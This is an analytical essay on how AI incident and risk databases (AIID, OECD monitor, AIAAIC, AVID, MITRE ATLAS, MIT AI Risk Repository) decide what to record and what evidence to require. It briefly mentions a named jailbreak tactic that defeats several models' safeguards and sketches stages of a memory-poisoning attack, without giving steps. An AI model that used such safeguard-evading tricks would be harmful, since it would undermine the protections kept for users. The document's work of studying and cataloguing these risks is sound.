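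Some argue that facial recognition harms people even when it works perfectly, whereas waiting for a wrong match assumes that the harm lies in the system's mistakes. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid Final Press Release* (2023) describes Red Wolf, a military system at checkpoints in Hebron that scans Palestinians' faces without their knowledge or consent and compares them with stored biometric records. Amnesty found strong evidence of a link to Wolf Pack, a large database that includes where Palestinians live, who their relatives are and whether the Israeli authorities want them for questioning. Amnesty considers facial recognition for surveillance incompatible with human rights. If that is right, every scan harms someone, however accurate the system is.

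The editors' condition was also hard to satisfy. When soldiers turn someone back at a checkpoint, that person may not know that software was involved, let alone that it mistook them for someone else. The army is much better placed to know, but has little reason to publish its errors. The lack of a documented misidentification was therefore weak evidence that none had occurred. The definition of an issue allows for this by including harms that have gone unnoticed.

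Soldiers might impose the same searches and delays without the cameras, but they would be much less likely to collect the same data. According to the OECD's *Israeli Military Enforces AI Surveillance Quotas on Palestinians via 'Blue Wolf' System* (2022), soldiers in the West Bank had to upload personal data and photographs of at least 50 Palestinians per shift to Blue Wolf, a related facial-recognition system. The people they photographed included children and the elderly. The army would have had little use for such a quota without a system to process the pictures. The OECD's monitor classifies the case as an incident, and its software-generated explanation lists the violation of privacy and human rights as the harm.

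The AIID eventually did much the same. Its *Incident 368* covers the monitoring of Palestinians in the West Bank through Blue Wolf, and the entry's ten reports probably include most or all of those that editors had held back. The description mentions surveillance but no misidentification. All ten reports date from 2019 or 2021, before McGregor and colleagues published their paper, so the editors cannot have been relying on a misidentification reported afterwards. They seem to have changed their minds about what counted as harm.

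This probably happened quickly. A graph that McGregor and colleagues published on 9 December 2022 shows slightly more than 400 incidents, which suggests that editors had already issued number 368. The entry has no editor's note explaining the decision. Software that later applied MIT's risk categories to the entry classed the harm as an intentional compromise of privacy, which fits the rival view better than the idea of a system making mistakes.

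The issue tier was a poor fit for this case because editors and critics agreed that the army was using the system and disagreed about whether its use was harmful. Calling the reports issues would have kept them visible, but it would have described as "potential" what Amnesty regards as an ongoing violation. Version 2 gives editors a firmer basis for choosing "incident" because Atherton and McGregor list surveillance among the malicious uses that can implicate an AI system and have added privacy to the interests that editors can record as harmed.

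A database can also list systems instead of events. Slides by Carnegie Mellon University (2026) for a workshop at NIST, the American standards agency, describe catalogues of controversial AI systems with known or potential harms. These catalogues record details such as each system's location, sector and ethical concerns. One of them could have included Blue Wolf as soon as it became publicly known, without anyone having to identify a victim.

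### Hazards and controversies

The OECD also has two classes, which it defined in May 2024. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. The harm can be:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
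- a violation of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events that could *plausibly* lead to one of these harms. The two schemes resemble each other partly because the same people worked on both. The Digital Safety Research Institute, where Kevin Paeth and Sean McGregor worked, reports that both men helped draft the OECD's definitions as experts and drew on their experience with the AIID.

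The schemes differ on whether near harm counts as an incident. If a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot just before it hits someone, the AIID records an incident. Under the OECD's definitions, the same event is a hazard because nobody was hurt. Differences between the two databases' incident counts may therefore partly reflect how each treats near harm.

The word "plausibly" also leaves a lot to judgement, and the OECD uses language models to make that judgement. They classify the event from a summary and then classify each news article about it. If the articles disagree, the event gets the most common label. Suppose one newspaper documents an injury and two others only warn that the product is dangerous. The models could reasonably label the two warnings as hazards, and the event would become a hazard despite the documented injury. A majority vote is a bad way to establish whether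 harm occurred, because one good source is enough to show that it did.

The AIAAIC Repository has a broader scope, which AIAAIC describes as incidents and controversies "driven by and relating to AI, algorithms, and automation", so it can include software that doesn't use AI. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) quotes AIAAIC's definition of an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. Unlike the AIID's definition, this one requires the event to become public, although in practice the AIID also depends on public sources.

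According to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), AIAAIC pays particular attention to broader effects such as job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. In September 2024 the database had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues, with issues making up about 29% of the total. A company that exaggerates what its AI product can do might well appear in AIAAIC, whereas an AIID editor would first ask whom the exaggeration had harmed.

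Including controversies solves part of the problem of unrealised harm. People often object to a system before anyone can prove that it has injured somebody, and it is easy to verify that they objected. The checkpoint system would have qualified on this basis. But public attention is a poor guide to danger, because a technical flaw that only a few specialists understand may cause no controversy until someone exploits it.

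### Waiting for a definition

AVID does not require a harmful event either. Its maintainers have been more cautious about deciding when individual failures amount to a general weakness. In an example from its documentation, AVID recorded gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased as a single general vulnerability and attached two reports as evidence. Each report measured the bias in a different context, with its own data and metrics.

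In 2026 AVID stopped adding vulnerabilities "for the time being", because the field had not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. Majumdar, who announced the change in *What's New in AVID* along with 277 new reports, hopes to develop a standard definition with other organisations. Until then, AVID will keep every new submission as a report.

Oddly, AVID doesn't call the flaws in many of the new reports vulnerabilities, even though they have CVE numbers and computer security already calls them that. Other reports describe a trick that defeats the safeguards of several models, such as the "Hex Recipe Book" tactic. A failure that recurs across models seems to closely match the description of a vulnerability on AVID's own *Database* page.

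The freeze is still defensible as a temporary measure. If AVID's maintainers created hundreds of vulnerability entries now, they might have to merge or withdraw many of them once a standard existed, which would affect other people's citations. The evidence remains available in the meantime, but readers have to work out for themselves which reports describe the same weakness.

The databases would treat the same danger differently as it develops. The table shows this with the example of the assistant with a false memory, on the assumption that each stage becomes public.

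| Database | Researcher's paper | Red-team test | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATT&CK | Rejected | Rejected | Eligible |
| MITRE ATLAS | Feasible | Demonstrated | Realized |
| AI Incident Database | Issue | Usually an issue | Incident |
| OECD monitor | Hazard, if in the news | Hazard, if in the news | Incident, if in the news |
| AVID | Report | Report | Report |

Only ATLAS distinguishes all three stages. AVID would record how much evidence there was at each stage, but its classes would not show whether anyone had lost money.

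### Should a database wait for an incident?

The best argument for requiring an incident is that other people can check whether it happened. A reader can open a court filing and see whether it contains an invented case, but nobody can check a forecast that way. The requirement also limits the size of the database, since any single accident suggests dozens of others that could have happened.

Researchers benefit from the requirement too. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) assumes that publicly reported incidents reflect real harms and are therefore reasonable material for testing frameworks of AI risk. The study lists reporting bias as a limitation. If the databases also included hypothetical cases without labelling them, the assumption would be false.

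The main argument against the requirement is that it deals badly with dangers that are rare, new or catastrophic. Waiting for the first case does little damage when the harm is a false citation, because the court can correct the record and other lawyers can learn from it. If the first case is a disaster that kills thousands of people, the entry comes too late to help them. A database of past events may even give false comfort, because readers can mistake a lack of entries for a lack of danger. The altered street signs that fool machine-learning systems are a more modest example, since road-safety officials would want to know about them before a car misreads one and drives through a junction.

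Supporters of the requirement can reply that near misses usually come before disasters, and that the AIID accepts near harms. People who work in aviation have learned a great deal from near misses. But this reply applies only to dangers that give some warning, and an attacker who finds a serious flaw may keep it secret and succeed at the first attempt.

They can also reply that another database can hold the hypothetical cases. This is a good defence of ATT&CK, since MITRE also runs ATLAS, which covers feasible attacks on AI. It is less convincing for the AIID, which had no obvious place to send its backlog in 2022. The defence also depends on readers knowing about both databases and using them together.

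Opponents of the requirement can answer concerns about speculation by pointing out that a danger may be easy to check even if it has never hurt anyone. Anyone with access to the Kimi model can rerun the automated scanner that produced AVID's reports and see whether the results hold. An AIID entry about a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, however, records what public sources allege, and nobody can repeat the event to check. Some hypothetical dangers therefore have better evidence behind them than some incidents. Ideally, a database would label whether something has happened separately from how well it is documented.

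This answer covers only dangers that somebody can test. No experiment supports a forecast that AI systems will one day destabilise a government, but a catalogue built from published research, such as MIT's, can still include that forecast because it records what authors have argued.

ATLAS's labels and the two-tier designs of the AIID and the OECD address the main arguments on both sides, because they let people find unrealised dangers without inflating the count of real events. ATT&CK's rule addresses only the worry about speculation. AVID's freeze addresses a different problem, but AVID accepts laboratory results, so new weaknesses can enter the database early.

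Of the designs that accept both actual and potential harms, ATLAS's is the more informative for attacks, because a flaw that has worked on a realistic system deserves more urgent attention than one that has worked only in a paper. It would work poorly for many social harms, because a red team can test whether a chatbot leaks passwords but can't stage a realistic version of the Dutch benefits scandal. For such harms, editors can probably apply only two tiers reliably.

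Either design would be more useful if both classes shared the same categories. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that MIT now also uses its risk taxonomies to classify the events in its incident tracker. A researcher could use the shared categories to list dangers that experts have described but that have no recorded incident. Some of those dangers may never materialise, and others may already be causing harm that nobody has reported. The list would at least show planners where they cannot rely on past cases.

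## What evidence must support an entry?

Editors need a way to tell a well-supported submission from a rumour, whether or not their database requires actual harm. MITRE can ask for evidence that an attack technique works or that attackers use it. AIID editors have less evidence because they cannot inspect the events themselves and mostly read what journalists, litigants and victims have written about them.

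### What a source has to show

A source has to show that the event occurred and when, that an AI system was involved, and that harm or near harm followed. Atherton and McGregor want at least one source that clearly supports all of this, so an editor shouldn't build an incident from one article about a harm and another that only speculates that AI was involved.

AI involvement is often the hardest part of an entry to support. An editor can rely on a named system, an explicit admission, a technical description or a credible attribution, but must not guess at the developer. Editors should not name OpenAI just because a text reads like ChatGPT or because ChatGPT is widely used. Similarly, a propaganda account's language or favourite themes do not show that a government runs it. Editors also have to watch for source wording that stops short of claiming AI use, since "digitally altered" footage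 may have been made with ordinary editing software.

Useful evidence of harm includes specific losses, injuries, lost accounts, disrupted court proceedings and official action. Harms that nobody can observe directly are harder to prove. Paeth and colleagues report that people who label incidents often can't tell whether such a harm definitely occurred or only might have. The Australian patient could point to a false statement in her medical record, but she would find it much harder to show that the statement changed how a doctor treated her.

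Editors prefer to date an entry by when the harmful event happened. For a long-running episode, they use the first documented harm or the earliest identifiable event in a series. If they can't establish any of these dates, they use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then the first public report of the harm, and finally the source's publication date. This order matters to anyone studying trends, because if editors used only publication dates, an algorithm that had discriminated for years would appear to have started the week a newspaper exposed it.

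### Which sources editors prefer

The source on which an editor builds a new entry is called the *baseline report*. It need not be the first article about the event. Atherton and McGregor rank the candidates as follows:

1. A primary public document that directly establishes the event, such as a court filing, a regulator's notice, a recall report or a company disclosure.
2. An independent report with clear sourcing, enough detail and a stable web address.
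3. A specialised or local source with facts that are unavailable elsewhere.
4. A first-hand social-media post, if it is the only direct evidence and editors can preserve or corroborate it.

When sources are equally good, editors choose the earliest one that readers can open without paying. They avoid rewrites that add no new reporting, and screenshots that nobody can trace to an original.

The ranking mostly reflects how close a source is to the event, not how likely its account is to be true. A court filing is in the top class, but the complaint that opens a lawsuit gives only one side's account, so it proves only that somebody sued and what they alleged. An article by a reporter who interviewed both sides could be better evidence of what happened, even though it ranks second. The condition on social-media posts is also loose, because preserving a post shows only that someone wrote it, and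 it takes corroboration to make the story more likely to be true.

Editors have to consider who wrote each source. The author might be the company that built the system, the organisation that used it, the injured party, an opponent in court, a regulator or a journalist, and each has different knowledge and interests.

Editors also check that a source is stable, and prefer a durable publisher's page, an official PDF or an archived copy. News sites move and delete articles, so editors save the full text with the report. They may remove adverts and menus but must not reword the article, so that anyone who doubts an entry can compare it with the original text.

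A company's statement is strong evidence of what it did but weak evidence of who was responsible. When Sullivan & Cromwell told a judge that its motion contained AI hallucinations, the admission embarrassed the firm, so it had no obvious reason to make it up. The firm also said that people had not followed its policies. That may well be right, but it puts the blame on individuals rather than the policies, so an editor should attribute that explanation to the firm.

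Admitting that AI was involved can serve the speaker's interest. An employer who has made an unpopular decision may prefer to blame an algorithm, and a lawyer who invented a citation would probably rather blame a chatbot. Companies can also be mistaken about their own systems. Atherton and McGregor think the strongest entries often combine primary documents with journalism, which is more independent but may rely on partial access or anonymous sources.

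### Publishing an allegation without judging it

Even a good mix of sources often leaves the main dispute unresolved. In those cases, the AIID publishes the allegation, labels it as an allegation, and lets others judge whether it is true.

Editors would find it hard to require proof, because they have no power to demand a company's records or question witnesses. Paeth and colleagues expect some facts to be missing even where the law requires companies to report. If editors waited for a court to rule, their warnings could come years late, and many disputes never reach a court.

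Editors still have to judge which accusations are credible enough to publish. A numbered entry in a public database looks more authoritative than the same accusation on social media, so its wording matters a lot. The table applies the rules in Atherton and McGregor to an invented case about a recruitment tool.

| What the editor has | Suitable title | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A lawsuit by rejected applicants | Employer's Screening Tool Allegedly Rejected Applicants Because of Age | Whether any of it is true |
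| The employer's admission that the tool rejected them, with a denial of discrimination | Employer's Screening Tool Rejected Older Applicants, Allegedly Because of Age | The reason for the rejections |
| A settlement in which the employer admits nothing | Employer's Screening Tool Allegedly Rejected Applicants Because of Age | Whether any of it is true |
| A court ruling against the employer | Employer's Screening Tool Discriminated Against Older Applicants, Court Found | Little, unless the employer appeals |

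The settlement doesn't change the title because companies sometimes settle to avoid the cost of a trial. An apology may also cover only part of a complaint. The guide's model title for the Sullivan & Cromwell case states outright that the motion contained AI-generated legal errors because the firm had admitted this. Official findings also have limits. The fine in *Mata v. Avianca* shows that a judge found the lawyers at fault, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI was.

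Careful wording helps people who read individual entries much more than people who count them, because a pending lawsuit and a court ruling each add one to the total. Editors have no standard field for recording the strength of the evidence, so a researcher who wants only official findings has to read the titles and reports.

The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, an AIID add-on that classifies the technical causes of incidents, shows how such a field might work. It marks each cause as "known" or "potential" and stores the relevant passage from the source and the annotator's reasoning. Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents with these labels in 2024. Labelling the claim itself as alleged, admitted or officially established should be easier, because it requires no technical knowledge.

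### A deepfake that may be real

These rules are hardest to apply to disputed videos, because whether AI was involved may depend on the output of a detection tool. Suppose a video appears to show a mayor taking a bribe shortly before an election. The mayor calls it a deepfake and files an official complaint. A newspaper runs the video through such a tool, which rates it as AI-generated, and a reader submits the newspaper's article to the AIID.

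The complaint documents a consequence, so the case depends on whether the video is fake. The mayor's word is poor evidence because a guilty mayor would also call it fake. The detection tool's rating is better evidence, but it is easy to overestimate. If the tool flags 90% of fake videos and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones, and one in five videos disputed by politicians is fake, then out of 100 disputed videos it would flag 18 of the 20 fakes and 8 of the 80 genuine ones. Only 18 of the 26 flagged videos, or about 69%, would be fake. An editor rarely knows any of these figures, and the tool may do worse on a compressed copy from social media.

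Atherton and McGregor warn that a detection tool's output may not be enough to state as fact that AI generated something. They suggest attributing the finding in the title, as in "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated". The editor could publish the mayor's case with a title like this and note that the claim of AI involvement comes from the newspaper's test. Waiting for a second opinion would also be reasonable, and probably better if the tool's rating is the only independent evidence.

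Suppose a forensic laboratory examines the original file and finds no sign of manipulation. If the submission is still in the queue, the editors should pause it. If the entry is already public, they should attach the laboratory's report and rewrite the title and description to say that experts disagree. Atherton and McGregor say that editors must not keep a confident claim about AI just because an earlier source made it.

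The guide is less clear about how long an entry can remain in this disputed state. A database of allegations could keep it forever, since somebody did allege a deepfake. The but-for test, however, depends on what is probable, so the case no longer passes if the video is as likely to be genuine as fake. The entry should stay only if other evidence supports AI involvement, such as a confession from the person who first posted the video.

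Finally, suppose a bystander produces footage of the same meeting from another angle. The evidence no longer supports the claim that AI was involved, so the editors should remove the entry from the incident collection. Moving it to the issue tier would make little sense, because a genuine recording of a bribe is not an AI hazard.

But the detection tool may itself be an AI system. If its wrong rating led an employer to dismiss the person who filmed the mayor, the dismissal would be a specific harm that passes the but-for test. The editors could then open a new incident about the tool's mistake. They should not just rewrite the old entry, because the event, the system and the victim would all be different.

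Removing an entry doesn't remove the copies that researchers may have downloaded or other trackers may have imported. A short notice at the old address, giving the reason for the withdrawal, would help their users more than a missing page. The notice would also make it harder for the mayor to keep citing the database as proof that the video was fake.

### How Wikipedia and the EU set the bar

Wikipedia also publishes claims that its editors have not investigated. Its verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check material against a reliable published source, and until 2012 the policy summed this up as "verifiability, not truth". The person who adds a disputed claim has to supply the source. Wikipedia normally accepts self-published material only for claims about its author, and only if the material isn't unduly self-serving. This is similar to the AIID's approach to company statements.

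Wikipedia is stricter than the AIID about serious accusations. It requires several high-quality sources for surprising or exceptional claims, whereas the AIID can accept an incident on the basis of one. They also differ on primary documents. The AIID puts court filings in its top class, but Wikipedia's policy on living people generally bars editors from using court records to support claims about them. A database meant to warn people has more reason to use a filing immediately than an encyclopedia, which can wait for a journalist to interpret it.

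According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to report a serious incident to the authorities immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". The provider must report within 15 days of the date when it, or where applicable the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

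The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) sets a causal threshold that is close in practice to the AIID's. It treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred in its concrete form without it. Indirect causes count, such as an incorrect scan analysis that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. The draft is narrower than the AIID on misuse. It covers only misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee and excludes users' unexpected errors, while the AIID includes deliberate scams whether or not anyone could have foreseen them.

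The bigger difference is in who makes the judgement and what happens next. A provider can inspect its own system but has an interest in finding no link. AIID editors don't have that interest, but they usually have no access to the system. Under *Article 73*, the provider may send an incomplete first report but must then investigate, so a weak early report does limited damage. No one is obliged to follow up an AIID entry. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also makes clear that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, though it does so in a reporting template for the most powerful general-purpose models, which a different article covers.

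The EU also lowers its threshold for the gravest harm. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, and within ten days at the latest. Wikipedia, by contrast, requires better sources for more serious accusations. Both approaches make sense because a regulator needs early warnings and an encyclopedia publishes to everyone. The AIID tries to warn people by publishing, so it has reasons both to lower and to raise its threshold as harm becomes more serious. Its guide sets the same standard of evidence for minor and fatal incidents.

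Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it may not produce many reports for some time. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect in July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, but not Article 73 itself. It also exempts most systems already on the market when those rules start, unless their designs change significantly. Providers could therefore argue that they have little to report before December 2027.

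### Is evidence from the press good enough?

The usual objection to the AIID's approach is that it admits false accusations and misses harms that nobody reported. Both complaints are fair, because newspapers do print accusations that turn out to be false, and reporters may never learn of a harm inside a company or a welfare office.

False accusations do the most damage to private individuals. A large company can publish a rebuttal, which editors can attach to the entry. Someone wrongly named as the maker of a deepfake has fewer options, and the word "allegedly" won't help much when an employer searches for their name. Atherton and McGregor set out detailed protections for victims, and prefer a description such as "elderly scam victims" to a name that adds nothing. For people accused of causing harm, editors must stay within the public record, but that record may be a single mistaken article.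 Atherton and McGregor do tell editors to look for contrary reporting, and not to accept weak allegations just because they fit a prior view of a company or country.

A stricter standard of evidence would reduce false accusations, but defenders of the current approach can reply that it would also exclude most victims. Suppose the AIID accepted only events that the responsible organisation had admitted or an official body had confirmed. The Australian patient's case would depend on whether her clinic or the software company chose to confirm her account. The Florida families whom scammers targeted with fake pictures of their missing dogs would need an official finding about a crime that police may never solve. Lawyers' false citations would qualify easily, because courts write decisions about them, and Charlotin's 979 cases could dominate the database.

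The AIID has no field that separates allegations from findings, so it is hard to check whether a findings-only database would exclude most victims. But it seems clear that it would over-represent people whose harm was brought before a court or regulator, and omit many who cannot afford a lawyer.

The reply justifies a low standard of evidence for recording that an incident happened. It gives much less support to naming a private person as the culprit, because the entry would usually warn readers just as well without the name. Editors could accept a single credible source for the incident but require a second independent source, an admission or an official finding before naming a private individual as responsible. That would bring the AIID closer to Wikipedia's treatment of living people without excluding any victims.

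## How does a catalogue built from published research decide which risks to add?

The researchers who run the MIT AI Risk Repository copy risks out of published documents, so their main decision is whether to accept a document. If they accept it, they add the risks it lists, regardless of how well its authors support them.

Anyone can suggest a document through a form on the project's website or by emailing the project lead. People can also use the form to point out missing risks, but the published procedure covers only how frameworks are screened. Someone who notices a missing risk will probably do best to find a framework that names it, or to write one.

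### Which documents qualify

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, the preprint behind the database, accept reviews, articles and reports that mainly propose a framework, taxonomy or other structured classification of AI risks. The risks must occur in more than one place and industry. The preprint defines an AI risk very broadly, as any possible unfortunate event connected with developing or deploying AI. It rules out:

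- book chapters, theses, commentaries, editorials and research protocols
- anything not in English
- documents about one location, one industry, one category of risk or one very specific tool, such as the image generator DALL-E
- discussions of AI's consequences that name no specific risks
- documents that only cite or discuss other people's classifications
- documents about abstract sources of risk, or about how an organisation should assess risk.

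Some of these exclusions only save work. Pilot searches suggested that book chapters and editorials would add many results to screen but few useful ones, and the team lacked the resources to find and translate documents in other languages. After registering their protocol in April 2024, Slattery and colleagues added two of the exclusions, one on single categories of risk and one on sources and assessment. They disclose this and explain that they wanted to keep only the most relevant documents.

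None of the criteria concerns research quality. Of the 65 documents accepted by March 2025, 25 were peer-reviewed articles, 22 preprints, 12 reports and 6 conference papers. Twenty-five of the 65 did not describe their methods in any detail, and only eight defined "risk". A reviewer at MIT mostly has to check that a document is of the right type, whereas an AIID editor has to find a source that supports the claim.

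Reviewers could disagree about whether a paper covers more than one category of risk, because the criteria don't define how broad a "category" is. The second version of the repository added a paper on how AI could harm nonhuman animals and another on malicious uses of generative AI. Each could be read as covering a single category. But the animal paper separates intentional harms, unintentional harms and lost benefits, so it could also be read as classifying several risks to one group of victims.

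### The original search

On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic research, and seven preprint servers. A paper matched if its title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI with a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". A paper that used only the terms "language models" or "machine learning" would not have matched.

With experts' suggestions, this produced 17,288 documents, too many for two people to read. They first compared their judgements on 23 of them and agreed on 21. They then used ASReview, a program that learns from people's decisions and moves the documents most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. The plan was to stop once they had:

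1. found all four of the papers they considered key
2. screened at least twice as many documents as they expected to be relevant
3. screened more than 10% of the total
4. seen nothing relevant in the last 50.

The first condition exposed a fault. Three of the key papers turned up, but the program had ranked the fourth several thousand places lower, which Slattery and colleagues attribute to a bug. When they switched to a different model, the missing paper was among its first two suggestions. Without a known paper to look for, they might have stopped too early without realising it.

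The reviewers screened 7,945 documents and left the other 9,343 unread because of the program's ranking. They assessed 91 in full. Of the 43 documents that qualified, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following references and citations, and 9 from experts.

The search alone would have found fewer than half of the original collection. That is a good reason to take suggestions from experts, although some of them had written documents already on the list and are likely to know work that resembles their own.

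### How later suggestions get in

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Updates* (December 2024) sets out a lighter procedure for additions. At least one reviewer screens each suggestion against the preprint's criteria. One author then extracts and codes the risks from each accepted document, and takes unclear cases to the core research team. The team keeps a public record of its inclusions and exclusions in the same spreadsheet as the database.

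The record of exclusions is the best feature of this procedure. If the team rejects a framework, its authors can see the decision and argue from the published criteria that it should have qualified. An outsider could also check a sample of the rejected documents, which is impossible if a database publishes only what it accepts.

According to the preprint's April 2025 revision, one reviewer extracted each risk and another coded it, whereas under the December procedure one person does both. Neither procedure has a second person routinely repeat the work, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves room for error and subjective bias.

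Updates have also fallen behind schedule. MIT planned one for every quarter of 2025 but released two versions that year, in April and December. By the 2026 journal version of the paper, the team was reviewing suggestions twice a year instead of about every three months.

The acceptance rate for suggestions seems to have fallen sharply. Between May 2024 and March 2025, the team received 44 suggestions and accepted 22. The journal version by Slattery and colleagues reports 122 suggestions and 31 acceptances. If the larger figures include the earlier ones, the team accepted only 9 of the next 78, or roughly one in nine. Reviewers may have become stricter, but it is at least as likely that the catalogue already included the best-known frameworks.

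### One risk, from document to row

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, a 2022 paper led by Laura Weidinger of DeepMind, was one of the four key papers, so nobody needed to suggest it. If a reader had, the reviewer would have accepted it. The paper is in English, proposes its own classification, and covers six areas of risk. It also deals with language models, which are a broad class of AI rather than one specific tool.

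One of the six areas, "Misinformation Harms", includes the risk that a model will cause material harm by spreading false or poor information, for example in medicine or law. The extractor copies the names and descriptions of the area and the risk into the spreadsheet, along with the paper's title, authors and year and the page number, but nobody checks whether a language model has ever caused this kind of harm.

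The coder then applies two taxonomies. The *causal taxonomy* records who or what causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and when the risk arises. The *domain taxonomy* sorts risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives the definitions, which point to these codes:

| Field | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
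| Entity | AI | The model produces the false information |
| Intent | Unintentional | Weidinger's paper puts deliberate disinformation in a different area |
| Timing | Post-deployment | People must be using the model before they can rely on it |
| Subdomain | False or misleading information | The description closely matches the definition |

Other risks are harder to code. One document describes generative models' heavy use of electricity, cooling water and rare metals. Because they use these resources both before and after deployment, the coder enters "Other" for timing. AI-generated disinformation could belong under misinformation or under malicious use, and the coder has to choose one.

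Coders follow the original wording and try not to interpret it. This keeps the rows faithful to their sources, but it also preserves careless phrasing. If an author writes that "the model generates" biased text, the coder will enter AI as the cause, even if the author ultimately blames the developers for the bias. The April 2025 preprint attributes 41% of risks to AI and 39% to humans, but these figures reflect how researchers write about risk at least as much as what causes it.

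### How many risks are there?

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced Version 4 and gave a history of the earlier versions. The initiative's site index lists other work from April 2026 but no later version of the repository.

| Version | Date | Frameworks added | Total frameworks | Risk categories added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2024 | 43 | 43 | About 770 |
| 2 | December 2024 | 13 | 56 | About 300 |
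| 3 | April 2025 | 9 | 65 | About 600 |
| 4 | December 2025 | 9 | 74 | About 200 |

The frameworks add up to 74, which matches the figure on the repository's main page. But MIT's home page still lists more than 1,700 risks from 65 frameworks, which combines Version 4's risk count with Version 3's framework count. Both totals are also out of date in the closing description of the Version 4 announcement.

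The four additions come to about 1,870 risks, but *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the journal version published on 30 March, reports 1,725. Rounding could explain the difference up to Version 3, when the exact total was 1,612. It can't explain the difference in Version 4, when MIT announced about 200 new risks but the total rose by only 113. The maintainers may have removed or merged some older rows.

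The totals also overstate the number of risks. They include both categories and subcategories, so "Misinformation Harms" and the two risks within it could make three entries. Of the 1,612 risks in Version 3, the team discarded 87 during causal coding because they did not fit its definition of risk, and found another 135 too vague to code by cause, leaving 1,390.

Two of the frameworks contributed no codable risks. One is the AI Verify Foundation's summary report on a model for predicting credit risk. Judging by its title, it should have failed the screening because it concerns one model in one industry.

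### Repetition can look like confirmation

If ten qualifying documents name the same risk, the catalogue may give it ten rows, which a reader could easily mistake for ten independent judgements that the risk is real.

The source documents often aren't independent. The repository includes three related taxonomies led by Weidinger, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and two frameworks led by Wirtz. Twenty of the 65 documents in Version 3 were narrative reviews, which repeat claims from existing literature. If one paper includes a speculative danger without evidence and five reviews add it to their classifications, the repository would have six rows for that danger but still no evidence for it.

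Slattery and colleagues say they are mapping the literature, not certifying risks. They write that inclusion "should not be interpreted as an endorsement" of how a source frames a risk or how much the risk matters. The database does not estimate likelihood or impact, and MIT covers severity in a separate survey of 272 experts. In *Naming the unseen*, an outside analysis for privacy professionals, Previtali and Furtado also describe the repository as a synthesis of existing work, not a new model.

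This reply is convincing for individual entries. When a row gives a quotation and a page number, anyone can open the document and check that an author described the risk. MIT calls these details "supporting evidence", which is accurate if readers take them as evidence only that someone described the risk.

The reply works less well for the percentages. Slattery and colleagues call AI welfare and rights "relatively underexplored" because the subject accounts for less than 1% of the risks and appears in only 3% of the documents. But their criteria exclude documents about a single category of risk. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 paper by Long, Sebo and colleagues that the journal version cites, would probably be excluded for that reason, as would any other paper devoted to the subject. The percentages therefore measure how seldom broad frameworks mention AI welfare, not how much researchers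 have written about it.

### Risks that nobody has published

Conversely, a danger can be well known to the people who deal with it and still be missing from the catalogue. Slattery and colleagues note that most of the influential companies building the largest models have contributed no frameworks. Google DeepMind is the main exception, and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic co-authored one paper it led. Companies are often the first to see their own systems fail, so this is a serious gap, and a repository of published work can't fill it until they publish.

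The criteria can also delay the addition of risks that are already published. A new risk will often appear first in a paper about that risk alone, which the rule against single categories excludes. The catalogue can then add the risk only after a broader framework includes it.

The team has sometimes been flexible about what it adds. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, covers risks that arise when AI systems interact, such as collusion and failures that spread from one system to another. The team added the report after the original search and created a new subdomain for multi-agent risks, which brought the domain taxonomy from 23 subdomains to 24.

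Preprints also qualify, so someone could post a broad taxonomy that includes a risk they want added, then suggest the preprint through the form. This makes the repository more open than its academic method implies, and the rule keeps out very little speculation if it is listed with other risks.

### Frameworks built from incidents

Version 4 added two frameworks based on reported incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* analyses 499 publicly reported incidents. The MITRE report *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024) draws on 135 incidents involving chatbots and similar systems. Neither proves that each incident happened as reported, but the risks they list are based on more than speculation.

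The repository makes little use of this advantage. It takes each framework's categories but not the incidents behind them, so a risk found in dozens of cases gets the same kind of row as one that somebody merely thought possible. Most of the 499 incidents arose from the way people used a system but harmed people other than its users, and such rows can't record that pattern.

Some frameworks in the repository summarize past incidents instead of predicting new ones. Their risks will match entries in an incident database because they were drawn from similar records. A researcher who compares the repository with such a database to see which predicted risks have occurred should exclude these frameworks first.

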